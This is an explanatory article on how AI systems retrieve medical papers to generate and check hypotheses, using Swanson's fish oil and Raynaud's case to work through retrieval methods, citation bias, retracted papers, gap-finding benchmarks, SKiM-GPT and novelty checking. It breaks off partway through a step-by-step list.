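# How AI systems use the medical literature to generate hypotheses, and whether it ties them to existing work

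## What it means to draw a medical hypothesis from the literature

A medical hypothesis is a proposed explanation or prediction about health or disease that nobody has yet tested well enough to settle. Researchers often arrive at one by reading what others have found, noticing what the findings leave open, and proposing an answer. The literature is now too large for this method. PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers, holds more than 37 million abstracts. In *SKiM-GPT*, Freeman, Millikin and colleagues (2025) compared a tool that checks hypotheses against abstracts with human experts, who took more than eight hours each, on average, to get through 159 abstracts.

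Some AI systems now search medical papers, pass the results to a language model, and have the model write a hypothesis. The papers can supply facts that the model lacks, and they give researchers something to check the hypothesis against. They may also keep the hypothesis close to existing work.

### Three kinds of medical hypothesis

*A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in defining a hypothesis as a tentative explanation or prediction, worded so that evidence could show it to be false. "Fish oil is good for the circulation" is too vague to qualify, but "Fish oil capsules delay the finger spasms that cold brings on in certain patients" qualifies because someone can give people the capsules and time how long the spasms take to start. Research on AI and medicine uses the word for at least three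 different things.

A *mechanism or treatment claim* is a proposal that a drug helps treat a disease, usually through a gene or bodily process. Freeman and colleagues use a fill-in-the-blank sentence for such claims, in which a drug treats a disease through its interaction with a gene. One of their examples is that the cancer drug erlotinib treats breast cancer through its effect on the gene EGFR. Testing such a claim requires laboratory work and, if that goes well, studies in patients.

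A *clinical research question* specifies a group of patients, a treatment, a comparison, and an outcome to measure, but includes no claim about the answer. For example, in adults with a given disease, does this capsule delay attacks longer than a dummy capsule? A good question addresses a knowledge gap, meaning something that published work leaves open, and it is still a good question if the answer turns out to be no.

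A *method design* proposes a piece of medical AI. For example, it might propose that a program will find small tumors more often if it compares a patient's new chest scan with the previous one than if it looks at the new scan alone. This is a claim about software, so a team can check it by running code on stored scans. The Medical AI Scientist, an agent system (a language model set up to take several steps by itself), reads clinical and technical papers and proposes designs of this sort.

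Results for one kind of hypothesis may not hold for the others. A system can vary a method design almost endlessly and learn quickly which versions work. Originality alone means little for treatment claims, because pairing a random drug with a random disease will often yield a claim that nobody has published, and nearly all such claims will be false.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The idea that a search of the literature could produce a medical hypothesis goes back to Don Swanson of the University of Chicago. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician. In 1986 he coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for published facts that nobody has put together. He attributed the problem to specialization. Scientists cope with the growth of research by dividing into fields small enough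 to follow, and each field then reads mostly its own papers. One field may establish that A affects B, and another that B affects C, without anyone noticing that A might affect C.

Swanson's first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers tighten until blood stops flowing. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, retraces the steps. Swanson searched the literature on Raynaud's (C) and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and less flexible red blood cells. These blood factors became the middle term (B). Swanson then looked for articles about them whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Those articles showed that fish oil in the diet (A) lowers blood viscosity and makes red cells more flexible, the opposite of the abnormalities reported in Raynaud's patients.

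*Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) bases its argument on 25 articles about fish oil and the blood and 34 about similar blood changes and Raynaud's. The citations gave no hint of a connection between the two groups. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) turned this isolation into a test that anyone can apply, counting two literatures as isolated if neither cites the other and no later article cites both. Swanson and Smalheiser noted that the test can rule out that anyone had suggested fish oil for Raynaud's in print, but not that some doctor had already thought of it.

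They wrote that the chain draws attention to an association that may deserve investigation, but does not "prove" that A affects C. One reason for caution is that viscous blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing it, in which case thinning the blood would do nothing. Another is that a second chain can point the opposite way from the first. Some clinical evidence suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect connection, apparently unreported until then, by which the drug might instead worsen patients' cognitive problems.

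### What the trials found

A trial of fish oil followed within two years. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College reported first results in April 1988 and the full study as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which, and followed them for 17 weeks. The researchers cooled the patients' hands in water and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes at six weeks.

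The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, but not in those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as systemic sclerosis. At the start, cold brought on an attack in eleven patients with primary Raynaud's in the fish oil group and nine in the olive oil group. When the researchers repeated the test at six or twelve weeks, five of the eleven no longer had an attack, compared with one of the nine.

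Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented the first report as support for the method. The report supports the conclusion, at least for some patients, but gives much less support to the reasoning. The Albany group expected a benefit for a different reason, that fish oil improves how blood vessels respond when their blood supply is restricted. Their main results are times, pressures and blood flow in the fingers. A treatment can work for a reason other than the hypothesized one, and a trial of this design cannot distinguish the two cases.

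Later evidence has not settled whether fish oil helps people with Raynaud's. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) pooled randomized trials, but only three tested essential fatty acids, the family that includes fish oil's active ingredients. It found no significant benefit from the nutritional supplements tested and judged most of the trials poor. *Complementary therapies for patients with systemic sclerosis* (Showalter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2019) describes two small trials of related fatty acids with conflicting results. In one, 21 patients took evening primrose oil or a placebo for eight weeks, and those on the oil had fewer and shorter attacks, though not milder ones. In the other, 25 patients with systemic sclerosis took a fatty acid or a placebo for six months, and blood flow in their fingers responded to cold the same way in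 both groups. No large randomized trials in systemic sclerosis existed when that review appeared. The fish oil hypothesis therefore remains plausible and partly supported more than three decades after its first test.

Swanson's second example has fared better, at least by its proponents' count. He found eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. One was that magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that crosses the surface of the brain and may play a part in migraine. By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than twelve research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when they took supplements.

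Two successes do not show how often the method fails. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, replicated the fish oil discovery and developed computer searches to support others like it. A later re-test gives a better idea of the odds. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* started from Raynaud's, collected everything that shared intermediate terms with it, and ranked the results by the number of terms they shared. Fish oil came 1,025th, and magnesium came 166th on the equivalent list for migraine. The paper warns against treating Swanson's answers as the only correct ones, so a low rank is not necessarily an error. But these ranks show that chains of this kind are plentiful, and that most of the difficulty lies in choosing among them. Swanson and Smalheiser left that choice to experts in the subject. Their program, ARROWSMITH,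 could suggest candidates for a second literature to set beside the first and list the words that two sets of article titles had in common. The user picked the candidate and worked out whether the shared words pointed to a real argument.

### The terms, with Raynaud's as the example

A *language model* is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next. Unlike ARROWSMITH, which lists candidates and shared words, it can write out the whole argument, and it can do so without searching for anything. A current model asked for an unusual treatment for Raynaud's may well answer "fish oil", because Swanson's story appears in so many articles and textbooks. The knowledge a model can use from training alone is called its *parametric knowledge*.

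*Retrieval* means searching a collection of papers or a database and giving the results to the model as text to read. The search can return irrelevant abstracts, which can mislead the model. Freeman and colleagues give the example of AHR, which in some abstracts is a gene, the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, and in others is a statistic, the adjusted hazard ratio. Simple text matching returns both.

A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. Invented references are the best-known medical case. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) cites a check of 115 references that ChatGPT-3.5 produced, of which 47% did not exist, 46% existed but contained errors, and 7% were real and accurate. Those figures are out of date, since the model dates from 2022. In another comparison in the same review, the rate of invented references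 fell from 55% with GPT-3.5 to 18% with GPT-4. A false statement about biology that comes with a real reference is harder to spot than an invented reference.

*Grounding* a hypothesis means tying its statements to evidence that a reader can look up. In the fish oil case, one group of papers supports the claim that fish oil lowers blood viscosity, and another supports the claim that some Raynaud's patients have viscous blood. No paper from before 1986 supports the conclusion that fish oil will help these patients. A grounded hypothesis therefore has support for its premises but draws a conclusion that goes beyond them, since a conclusion that already had a source would not be new.

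*Novelty* is how far an idea differs from existing work, so it depends on which work the idea is compared with. Suppose a system reads only Swanson's 34 papers on Raynaud's and proposes fish oil as a treatment. The idea has *local novelty* because it is new relative to those papers, but it has no *global novelty* because a wider search today would show that it is about forty years old.

*Diversity* is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another. Ten proposals for treating Raynaud's, each with a different plant or fish oil, make a narrow set, even if nobody has tried nine of the oils. A set with one oil, one heated glove, one nerve injection and one blood pressure drug is more diverse, although each idea may be less novel.

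*Anchoring* is the tendency of a system's ideas to stay close to the papers it was given. Calcium channel blockers, which relax blood vessels, are the usual first drugs for Raynaud's. If a system reads twenty papers about them and then proposes mostly new doses and close chemical relatives, the papers have anchored it.

A model that retrieves no papers is still influenced by the literature, since its training text includes a great deal of it. Alkan and colleagues worry that models will paraphrase existing knowledge or reinforce the views that dominate their training data. Gong and colleagues raise a similar concern about medical research questions. Comparing a model that has retrieved papers with one that has not therefore means comparing two ways published work reaches the output.

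### Why medicine asks for evidence first

Researchers in computing can test even a weak idea by running code, see whether it fails or changes a score, and try again the same day. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation across the sciences, attributes computing's lead in automation to this fast feedback. It places medicine among the fields where automation is most constrained, because clinical claims depend on patient safety, slow validation and people who are accountable for the result.

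The fish oil trial took 17 weeks and 32 volunteers, and it left the question open. Running a trial of that size for each of the 1,024 candidates that ranked above fish oil, one after another, would take more than three centuries and some 32,000 patients, and some of the candidates would do harm. Doctors therefore want reasons to expect a benefit before they begin a trial, and published evidence is the easiest place to find them. Such reasons matter less for method designs that a team can check on stored data, until the software starts to influence patient care.

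Requiring support from the literature favors well-studied ideas, because they are the easiest to support. Reading the literature first should make a system's ideas more accurate if the papers supply facts that the model lacks or would otherwise invent, and less original if the papers keep it close to existing ideas. Neither accuracy nor originality will change much if the model already learned the same facts in training, and a search that returns the wrong papers could make both worse.

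Swanson's fish oil hypothesis does not fit a simple trade-off between originality and grounding in the literature. It was original because he drew it from papers in two fields that ignored each other. The 34 articles on Raynaud's would not have led anyone to the idea without the 25 on fish oil.

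## How a system chooses the papers it reads

A system that starts from Raynaud's disease can show its language model only a tiny part of PubMed. It turns the topic into a search, gets back a ranked list of papers, and keeps a few of them. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of doing this on machine learning topics. It started with the 2,000 most relevant recent papers for each topic and narrowed them to eight, and the model saw only the titles and abstracts of those eight. Any other paper could influence the ideas only through what the model had learned in training.

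### Matching words with BM25

The simplest kind of search counts the words that a document shares with the query. BM25 (for "best matching") scores every document against the query in this way and returns the highest scorers. Medical systems still use it. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses BM25 to find PubMed papers for a model that proposes relations between genes, chemicals and diseases. The search covers only papers from before 2023, so that the model cannot read the later discoveries it is tested on.

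*Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020) gives the formula as the search software Lucene applies it. In slightly simpler notation, a document's score is the sum, over all the words in the query, of

IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length in words, and A is the average length in the collection. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. If n of the N documents in the collection contain the word, then

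IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where ln is the natural logarithm, as *Off the Beaten Path* (2016) specifies. A word that nearly every abstract contains adds almost nothing to the score, while the name of an uncommon disease adds a lot.

The constant k, usually 1.2, limits how much repeating a word raises a document's score. In a document of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its IDF by 1, two occurrences multiply it by 1.375, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. The constant b, usually 0.75, sets the size of the penalty for long documents. With b at 0, length has no effect, as *Integrating the Probabilistic Models BM25/BM25F into Lucene* (2009) notes.

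In an invented example, a system searches 1,000 abstracts, averaging 20 words each, for "Raynaud blood viscosity". One abstract has 20 words: "Raynaud patients had thicker blood than healthy volunteers of similar age, and cold water stopped blood flow in their fingers." Another has ten: "Fish oil lowered blood viscosity in healthy adults within weeks."

| Query word | Abstracts that contain it | IDF | Raynaud abstract | Fish oil abstract |
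|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raynaud | 10 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0 |
| blood | 300 | 1.20 | 1.65 | 1.51 |
| viscosity | 20 | 3.89 | 0 | 4.89 |
| Total | | | 6.21 | 6.40 |

The fish oil abstract ranks first, although it never mentions the disease, partly because it is short. Without BM25's length adjustment (b = 0), it would score 5.09 and come second. The Raynaud abstract reports exactly what the query is about but gets no credit for "thicker", because BM25 compares words, not meanings. If one of its 20 words had been "viscosity", it would have scored 10.10. Comparing words alone also causes the AHR mix-up between a gene and a statistic.

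The fish oil abstract scores zero for the one-word query "Raynaud". A search returns it only if whoever writes the query already suspects that blood viscosity matters, and finding that link was a large part of Swanson's work.

### Matching meaning with embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in space. The computer multiplies the lists position by position, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the length of each arrow. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Wang and colleagues used lists of 3,072 numbers, kept the 100 papers closest to the topic,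 and drew eight of those at random.

An embedding search can match "thicker blood" with "blood viscosity". But it favors papers that describe the topic in the usual way, and it can miss relevant papers from another field when the topic's name doesn't suggest the connection. For example, a search for "Raynaud's disease" could miss an abstract about fish oil and healthy adults because the two are not close in meaning.

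Venkatesh, Sudhakaran and Om Kumar (2026) write in *Beyond text* that general-purpose embedding models mishandle specialized clinical terms. Their system combines an embedding model adapted to biomedical text with BM25, a keyword search method, then uses a slower model to re-rank the candidates. BM25 did well by itself on biomedical questions, with about 73% of the relevant texts in its first ten results.

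### Following citations

Ranking by citations puts the most cited papers on a topic first. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a literature agent that weighs scientific influence alongside relevance and passes on only papers that have both. Ranking by citations favors landmark trials and well-known methods. It misses recent papers, which have had no time to collect citations, and good papers in small fields, where few people can cite them. The test by Wang and colleagues probably understates the effect, because every paper in their collection dated from January to July 2026. Citation counts differ much more between famous and obscure papers in a medical search that covers decades.

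Other methods link papers by co-citation, which occurs when a third paper cites both. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026), a system that drafts survey articles, finds 60 papers for each section by similarity and then adds the 20 most co-cited papers. Wang and colleagues tested a more elaborate version. It starts with the five papers closest to the topic and adds papers that mention the same tasks, methods or datasets. Then, for each paper collected so far, it adds the paper most often co-cited with it, if at least two papers cite both. Co-citation brings in work that specialists use together even when the wording differs, but it misses pairs that nobody has cited together yet.

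A system can also start from one core paper and read it with up to seven of its references. These papers are related, since the core paper's authors chose the references as background for their own argument. But the set contains nothing newer than the core paper, and it reflects those authors' citation habits. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) had a language model judge the references of 250 computer science papers. It rated only 51% of the references at least moderately relevant to the topic. Many of the others were standard methods or software. Authors also cited themselves and their direct co-authors about 2.5 times as often as the best automatic rankings did.

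In the same experiments, keyword searches written by a model found fewer than 20% of the papers that the authors had cited. Following the bibliographies of the results raised this above 80%, but that required a pool of 10,000 candidates. The top 20 papers in the best ranking, which are closer to what a model with room for a handful would see, included less than 10% of the cited papers.

The fifth method builds a chain of papers through time. Starting from a paper near the topic, it searches that paper's references and the later papers that cite it, adds whichever candidate scores higher, and repeats until the chain has four papers. Wang and colleagues merged two such chains and sorted the papers by date. The merged list traces how a line of work developed, and the model may propose the next step, but the list omits side branches. The sets of papers from this method were also more alike than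 those from any other method.

Swanson's case shows a limit of all three link-based methods. A system that follows only references and co-citations cannot move directly between two literatures as isolated as those on fish oil and Raynaud's were. The co-citation method also looks for shared terms, which is closer to what Swanson did, and "blood viscosity" could bring in the fish oil papers. But the method then ranks its candidates by closeness to the topic, which would push those papers down the list.

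Wang and colleagues found that the choice of method affected the variety of the ideas more than their average quality.

### The pull toward highly cited work

Even without a rule that rewards citations, models tend to name highly cited papers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to fill the gaps from memory. The papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those originally cited. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references that models produced in four fields. Among the references that existed, the median paper had 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields.

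*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026) compared PubMed with the free versions of four AI tools on four questions about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. The median article from PubMed had 31 citations, compared with 45 for Scite, 97 for Elicit, 102 for Consensus and 130 for ChatGPT-5 with web search.

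That is not necessarily a fault. Three specialists, who did not know which tool had found which article, judged 90% of ChatGPT-5's articles relevant, the highest share among the five tools. A doctor who wants the established evidence should get the famous trials, but a system looking for an overlooked idea has less to gain from them because so many people have already read them.

There is also evidence in the other direction. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Bing users reached papers with fewer citations after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chat to the search engine in February 2023. Preprint authors who used language models also cited newer and less-cited work. The preprints came from several sciences, so the result is not specific to medicine. The findings may differ because a search can return papers the model never memorized, whereas a model working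 from memory can name only papers that appeared often in its training data.

### Who writes the query

In many medical systems, the model writes the search query. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) built a typical pipeline for *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*. A model turns a doctor's question into a PubMed search, using MeSH terms, the standard subject headings that PubMed attaches to papers. The system fetches the abstracts, and the model discards those it classifies as irrelevant and summarizes the rest. Headache specialists who reviewed the results named missing key references among the main weaknesses.

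How a model frames a problem shapes its search before it retrieves any evidence. A model that treats Raynaud's as a disease of the blood vessels will look for drugs that relax them, and it may never search for blood viscosity.

Di Febo and colleagues found that rewording a question made no significant difference to the quality of the results. But all four versions of each question were about the same treatment, so the study didn't test the effect of changing the assumptions behind the question.

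Xiao and Yu (2026) tested the effect of a user's assumptions in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They gave agents questions about small fictional worlds, each made up of 19 to 29 short documents, and sometimes included a wrong hypothesis from the user. The wrong hypothesis cut the share of trials in which the search found any document opposing it by 56 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 41 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Haiku 4.5 found opposing documents as often as it did without the hypothesis, but its accuracy fell by 15 points, so its errors came after the search. The wrong hypothesis did not reduce Claude Opus 5's accuracy.

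When a document supporting the wrong answer came before one supporting the right answer in the results, nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. Medical papers are longer and less clear-cut than these documents, so the effect may not be the same size with them.

### Titles, abstracts and paywalls

Many systems read only abstracts because they are short and free. An abstract states the main result but often leaves out side effects, secondary measures that showed no effect, and details about the participants. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that figures often contain primary experimental evidence, which a text-only search misses.

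Searching only abstracts also misses whole papers. In a study of weather research, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) searched for "Spanish plume". Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results, and Google Scholar, which covers full text, returned 183. Library access also matters. OpenAI's agent Codex found 42 of 102 known articles without it and 82 after the researchers signed in to their university library.

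Limited access to full papers is also a barrier in medicine. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven agents searched for older research on a heart muscle protein, and 37% of the real papers they cited were closed or paywalled. The agents may have had access to little more than the abstracts of those papers.

### Results that nobody published

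Studies that find no effect are less likely to reach a journal. Suppose twenty teams each test the same useless drug. By the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, about one of them will see an effect by chance. If that team publishes and the other nineteen do not, a search returns one promising trial with no follow-up. A system looking for knowledge gaps may then propose testing the drug a twenty-first time. A better ranking method cannot prevent this, because the other nineteen trials are not in the collection. Trial registries, where teams list studies before they start, have records of some unpublished trials, but a system that searches only papers will miss them.

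BM25 is good at finding papers on little-studied diseases, because a rare disease name has a high IDF, but few such papers exist. A system that always takes the 100 nearest papers will fill the remaining places with work on more common diseases, and the model may use evidence from that work without making this clear. Citation ranking and co-citation do worse than BM25 here, because a small literature has few citations to count.

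The same applies to groups of patients whom researchers rarely study, or whose doctors publish in languages other than English and in regional journals. The main index behind *SurveyAgent-HKA* holds over 80 million papers, all in English. *Building better citation practices in public health research* recommends adding sources such as SciELO, which covers many Latin American journals, and warns that AI search tools miss whatever their index lacks.

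### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for serious errors or fraud. PubMed keeps the record and labels it as retracted, but neither BM25 nor cosine similarity takes the label into account. Ranking by citations can put a widely cited retracted paper at the top.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. It used 15 retracted articles, including the ten most cited retracted articles, and asked five questions about each, ranging from a request for a topic overview to whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed for research, did not do so for any article. In topic overviews, SciSpace presented retracted work without a warning for 8 articles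 and Microsoft Copilot for 2. Copilot's lower number may not mean it is better at recognizing retractions, because a tool also avoids this error when it fails to find the article.

MIT Technology Review got similar results in June 2025, according to an extract on beSpacific. It asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit drew on 5 of them, Perplexity on 11, Ai2 ScholarQA on 17 and Consensus on 18, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction. Some companies have since made changes, and one admitted that its search engine had lacked good retraction data until recently. Tools may be better at catching well-publicized retractions. Tay reports in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* that several tools, including Ai2 ScholarQA, did flag one such paper.

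A model cannot make up for a missing retraction label from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, they answered that the article had not been retracted. Asking a model to grade the papers it retrieves is no safer. Thelwall told Retraction Watch that ChatGPT had rated some retracted papers as high quality.

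The remedy is to check whether each paper has been retracted. The cancer center MSK found that three paid research tools handled retractions inconsistently, and its library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* advises checking important articles in PubMed or the Retraction Watch Database. Software can run the same check on every paper before the model reads it, but this catches only errors that a journal has already acted on.

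## How a system finds a gap and checks that an idea is new

Once a system has chosen its papers, it has to find a question they leave open and check that no other paper has already answered it. Language models do the first task fairly well. The second depends on another search, and if that search misses the one relevant paper, the result is the same as if nobody had studied the subject.

### Gaps that authors state and gaps that they don't

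In *GAPMAP*, Salem, White and colleagues (2025) sort knowledge gaps into two types. An *explicit gap* is one that authors state outright, often with a phrase such as "remains unknown" or "further research is needed". An *implicit gap* is one they don't mention but that follows from what they report. It may be a missing link in a chain of findings, a result from a narrow group that might not hold for a wider one, or a conflict between findings that nobody has tried to resolve.

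A review that calls for large trials in systemic sclerosis states a gap explicitly. The Albany trial of fish oil lasted 17 weeks, so whether the benefit lasts for years is an implicit gap. The connection Swanson found between fish oil and Raynaud's was also a gap, but its two halves were in separate literatures. In the *GAPMAP* tests, models infer gaps from a single paragraph or paper, which is easier than connecting separate literatures.

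### How well models find stated gaps

Salem and colleagues used two existing collections for explicit gaps. The first has 286 paragraphs from reports by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, with 657 labeled gap statements. Each model extracted the statements it identified as gaps, and a program counted an extraction as correct if its wording was close enough to a labeled statement.

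GPT-5 found 85% of the labeled statements (its recall), and 75% of the statements it extracted were on the list (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5's F1 score was 0.79. A model needs both high precision and high recall to score well. GPT-4o had a precision of 84% but found only 42% of the statements, so its F1 was 0.56. Among the seven models, Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta lets anyone download, scored higher than GPT-5, at 0.83.

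The second collection comes from 1,786 papers about COVID-19. Its gaps are harder to find, partly because the authors often signaled them with a surprising number or a contrast instead of a phrase like "remains unknown". GPT-5 found the labeled gap in 618 of 973 cases (63.5%) when the researchers split long sections into pieces of up to 1,000 words, and in 60.6% when they did not. No other model found more than 44%.

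Many sections contain several gaps, but the labels mark only one per section, so the researchers did not count plausible extra extractions as errors. This favors models that extract more, and GPT-5 extracted the most. The 63.5% is therefore closer to recall than to F1, and it is not directly comparable with the 0.79.

### Inferring gaps that nobody wrote down

For implicit gaps, Salem and colleagues adapted the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme for dividing arguments into parts. The model writes a *claim*, which is the gap, and the *grounds*, which are the passages that support it. It then adds a *warrant*, a sentence explaining why the grounds lead to the claim.

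In one of their examples, the grounds are that a compound improves a biological marker in mice and that the marker poorly predicts how human patients fare. The claim is that nobody knows whether the compound helps patients. A suitable warrant would be that a change in a marker is weak evidence of benefit when the marker does not track patients' health. Writing out the warrant lets a reader check the step from the evidence to the gap.

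The researchers took 212 paragraphs from 137 biomedical articles, each ending with a statement about what future research should do. They hid that statement and asked each model to infer it. A second language model judged whether any of the inferred claims matched the hidden statement in meaning. GPT-5 succeeded on 179 paragraphs (84.4%), GPT-4o on 80.7%, and Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, on 22.6%. The models saw three worked examples first. Without them, even GPT-5 produced vague restatements or unsupported guesses.

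The models also sorted their claims into more probable and less probable groups, and put 10% to 24% of the correct claims in the less probable group. A system that kept only the more probable claims would lose these.

This test is easier than it sounds. Each paragraph's authors already knew about the gap and wrote the paragraph to lead up to it, whereas a system looking for new hypotheses has to find gaps that authors missed. Models also weren't penalized for extra wrong claims, because one match was enough.

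In a pilot closer to the real task, GPT-4o read 24 whole papers from 19 fields and listed gaps, and 18 of the papers' corresponding authors reviewed the lists. Most (83%) agreed that the gaps were factually correct. Only 56% fully agreed that the questions were still open, and another 26% partly agreed. A later paper can fill a gap that an earlier one left open.

A tool is more helpful if it separates the gaps that authors stated from the ones it inferred. In the weather study by Al Kalbani and colleagues, Codex presented the gaps it listed as its own inferences from comparing articles, while Claude listed gaps that authors had stated and labeled them that way. The reviewer rated Claude's answer highest, but he found that all three tools included gaps much broader than the topic.

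### Empty cells in a table

A program can also compute gaps without a model inferring them. *Novelty-Aware Agentic Retrieval* (2026) sorts the papers it retrieves into a grid of seven problem classes by ten method families. The papers fill 10 of the 70 cells, and the system reports the other 60 as candidate gaps. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) builds a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the recorded relations between them, and looks for a relation that one item lacks but similar items have. It also collects limitations that papers report for several methods and that no method is claimed to solve.

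These procedures are reproducible, but they produce far more gaps than are useful. A grid of 1,000 drugs and 1,000 diseases has a million cells, nearly all of them empty. Systems therefore add a filter. *SGHA* (2026), which works on machine learning papers, has a language model classify each candidate gap as trivial, known but unsolved, already solved, or novel. It then discards the trivial and solved ones. The prompt includes an instruction to expect most gaps to be trivial.

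### SKiM-GPT and terms linked through a third term

SKiM-GPT, by Freeman and colleagues, automates the kind of chain Swanson built by hand. The user enters a disease (A), a list of possible middle terms such as genes (B), and a list of drugs (C).

The program first searches PubMed abstracts for these exact terms and counts how often they appear together. Suppose 50 of 1,000 abstracts mention a drug and 40 mention a gene. If the two were unrelated, about two abstracts would mention both. If twelve do, Fisher's exact test gives a very small probability that chance alone would produce an overlap that large. When a gene has a significant overlap with both the disease and the drug, the program lists the disease and the drug as possibly related.

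Next, a small language model reads each abstract and discards those irrelevant to the hypothesis. Training on labeled examples raised its accuracy from 68% to 86% on 72 test abstracts. The trained model kept 46 of the 48 relevant abstracts but also kept 8 of the 24 irrelevant ones. The designers accepted this because they preferred keeping some irrelevant abstracts to losing evidence.

Finally, a larger model reads the remaining abstracts and scores the hypothesis from −2 (strongly refuted) to +2 (strongly supported), with reasons and references.

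Four of the tool's authors scored 14 hypotheses for comparison with SKiM-GPT. Their agreement with the tool, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With the filter on, the tool's median score pointed in the same direction as theirs for all 14 hypotheses and fell within the range of their scores for 12. Processing the 159 abstracts took about 14 minutes and cost $8.62.

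In a second test, the researchers ran SKiM-GPT on the 20 top-ranked gene-drug combinations for breast cancer. It classified 19 correctly, confirming 16 and rejecting three. It gave no score for the other, which paired the gene SLN with the dye isosulfan blue and should have scored negative. In cancer papers, SLN usually stands for "sentinel lymph node", so the filter found no relevant abstracts.

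Most of the 16 confirmed combinations were well-known treatments, such as olaparib for cancers linked to the BRCA1 gene. Ranking by co-occurrence tends to produce such results because researchers write most often about the links they already know. The tests show that SKiM-GPT can weigh published evidence about as well as its authors can, but not how often it finds a new treatment.

Another experiment tested whether the model was judging the abstracts or relying on what it had learned in training. For 20 approved breast cancer drugs, it gave a median score of +2 to the hypothesis that the drug helps patients, even with no abstracts. When the researchers supplied invented abstracts reporting no benefit or harm, the scores followed the abstracts. The designers wanted this, but it also means that a poor selection of abstracts will lead to a poor score.

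Counts of how often terms appear together are also slow to reflect a change in medical opinion. Moore, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses*, tested this with peptic ulcers, which doctors once blamed on stress. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked ulcers to a bacterium in 1984, and the US National Institutes of Health accepted the bacterial cause in 1994. By co-occurrence alone, bacteria did not overtake stress until 2001. Scoring each hypothesis separately gave similar results for both. When the model compared them directly, using abstracts from one period at a time, it strongly favored bacteria from 1987 on.

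Moore and colleagues chose disputes whose outcomes they already knew, so the result may make the new method look better than it is. The slowness of simple counting matters more for finding gaps, because an idea that overturns the accepted view starts with very few papers, and a ranking by co-occurrence will put it near the bottom.

### The Idea Novelty Checker, step by step

When a system has a hypothesis, it needs to check whether anyone has published it already. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, built a tool for this called the Idea Novelty Checker. It works in four steps:

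1. Collect. A model writes search queries from the keywords of the idea and from titles that a paper about it might have. The system sends them to Semantic Scholar, a free index of papers. It also submits the whole idea to a search that matches passages of about 500 words. If the idea came from seed papers, it adds papers similar to those.
2. Filter. An embedding model compares the idea with every collected paper, and the system keeps the 100 closest.
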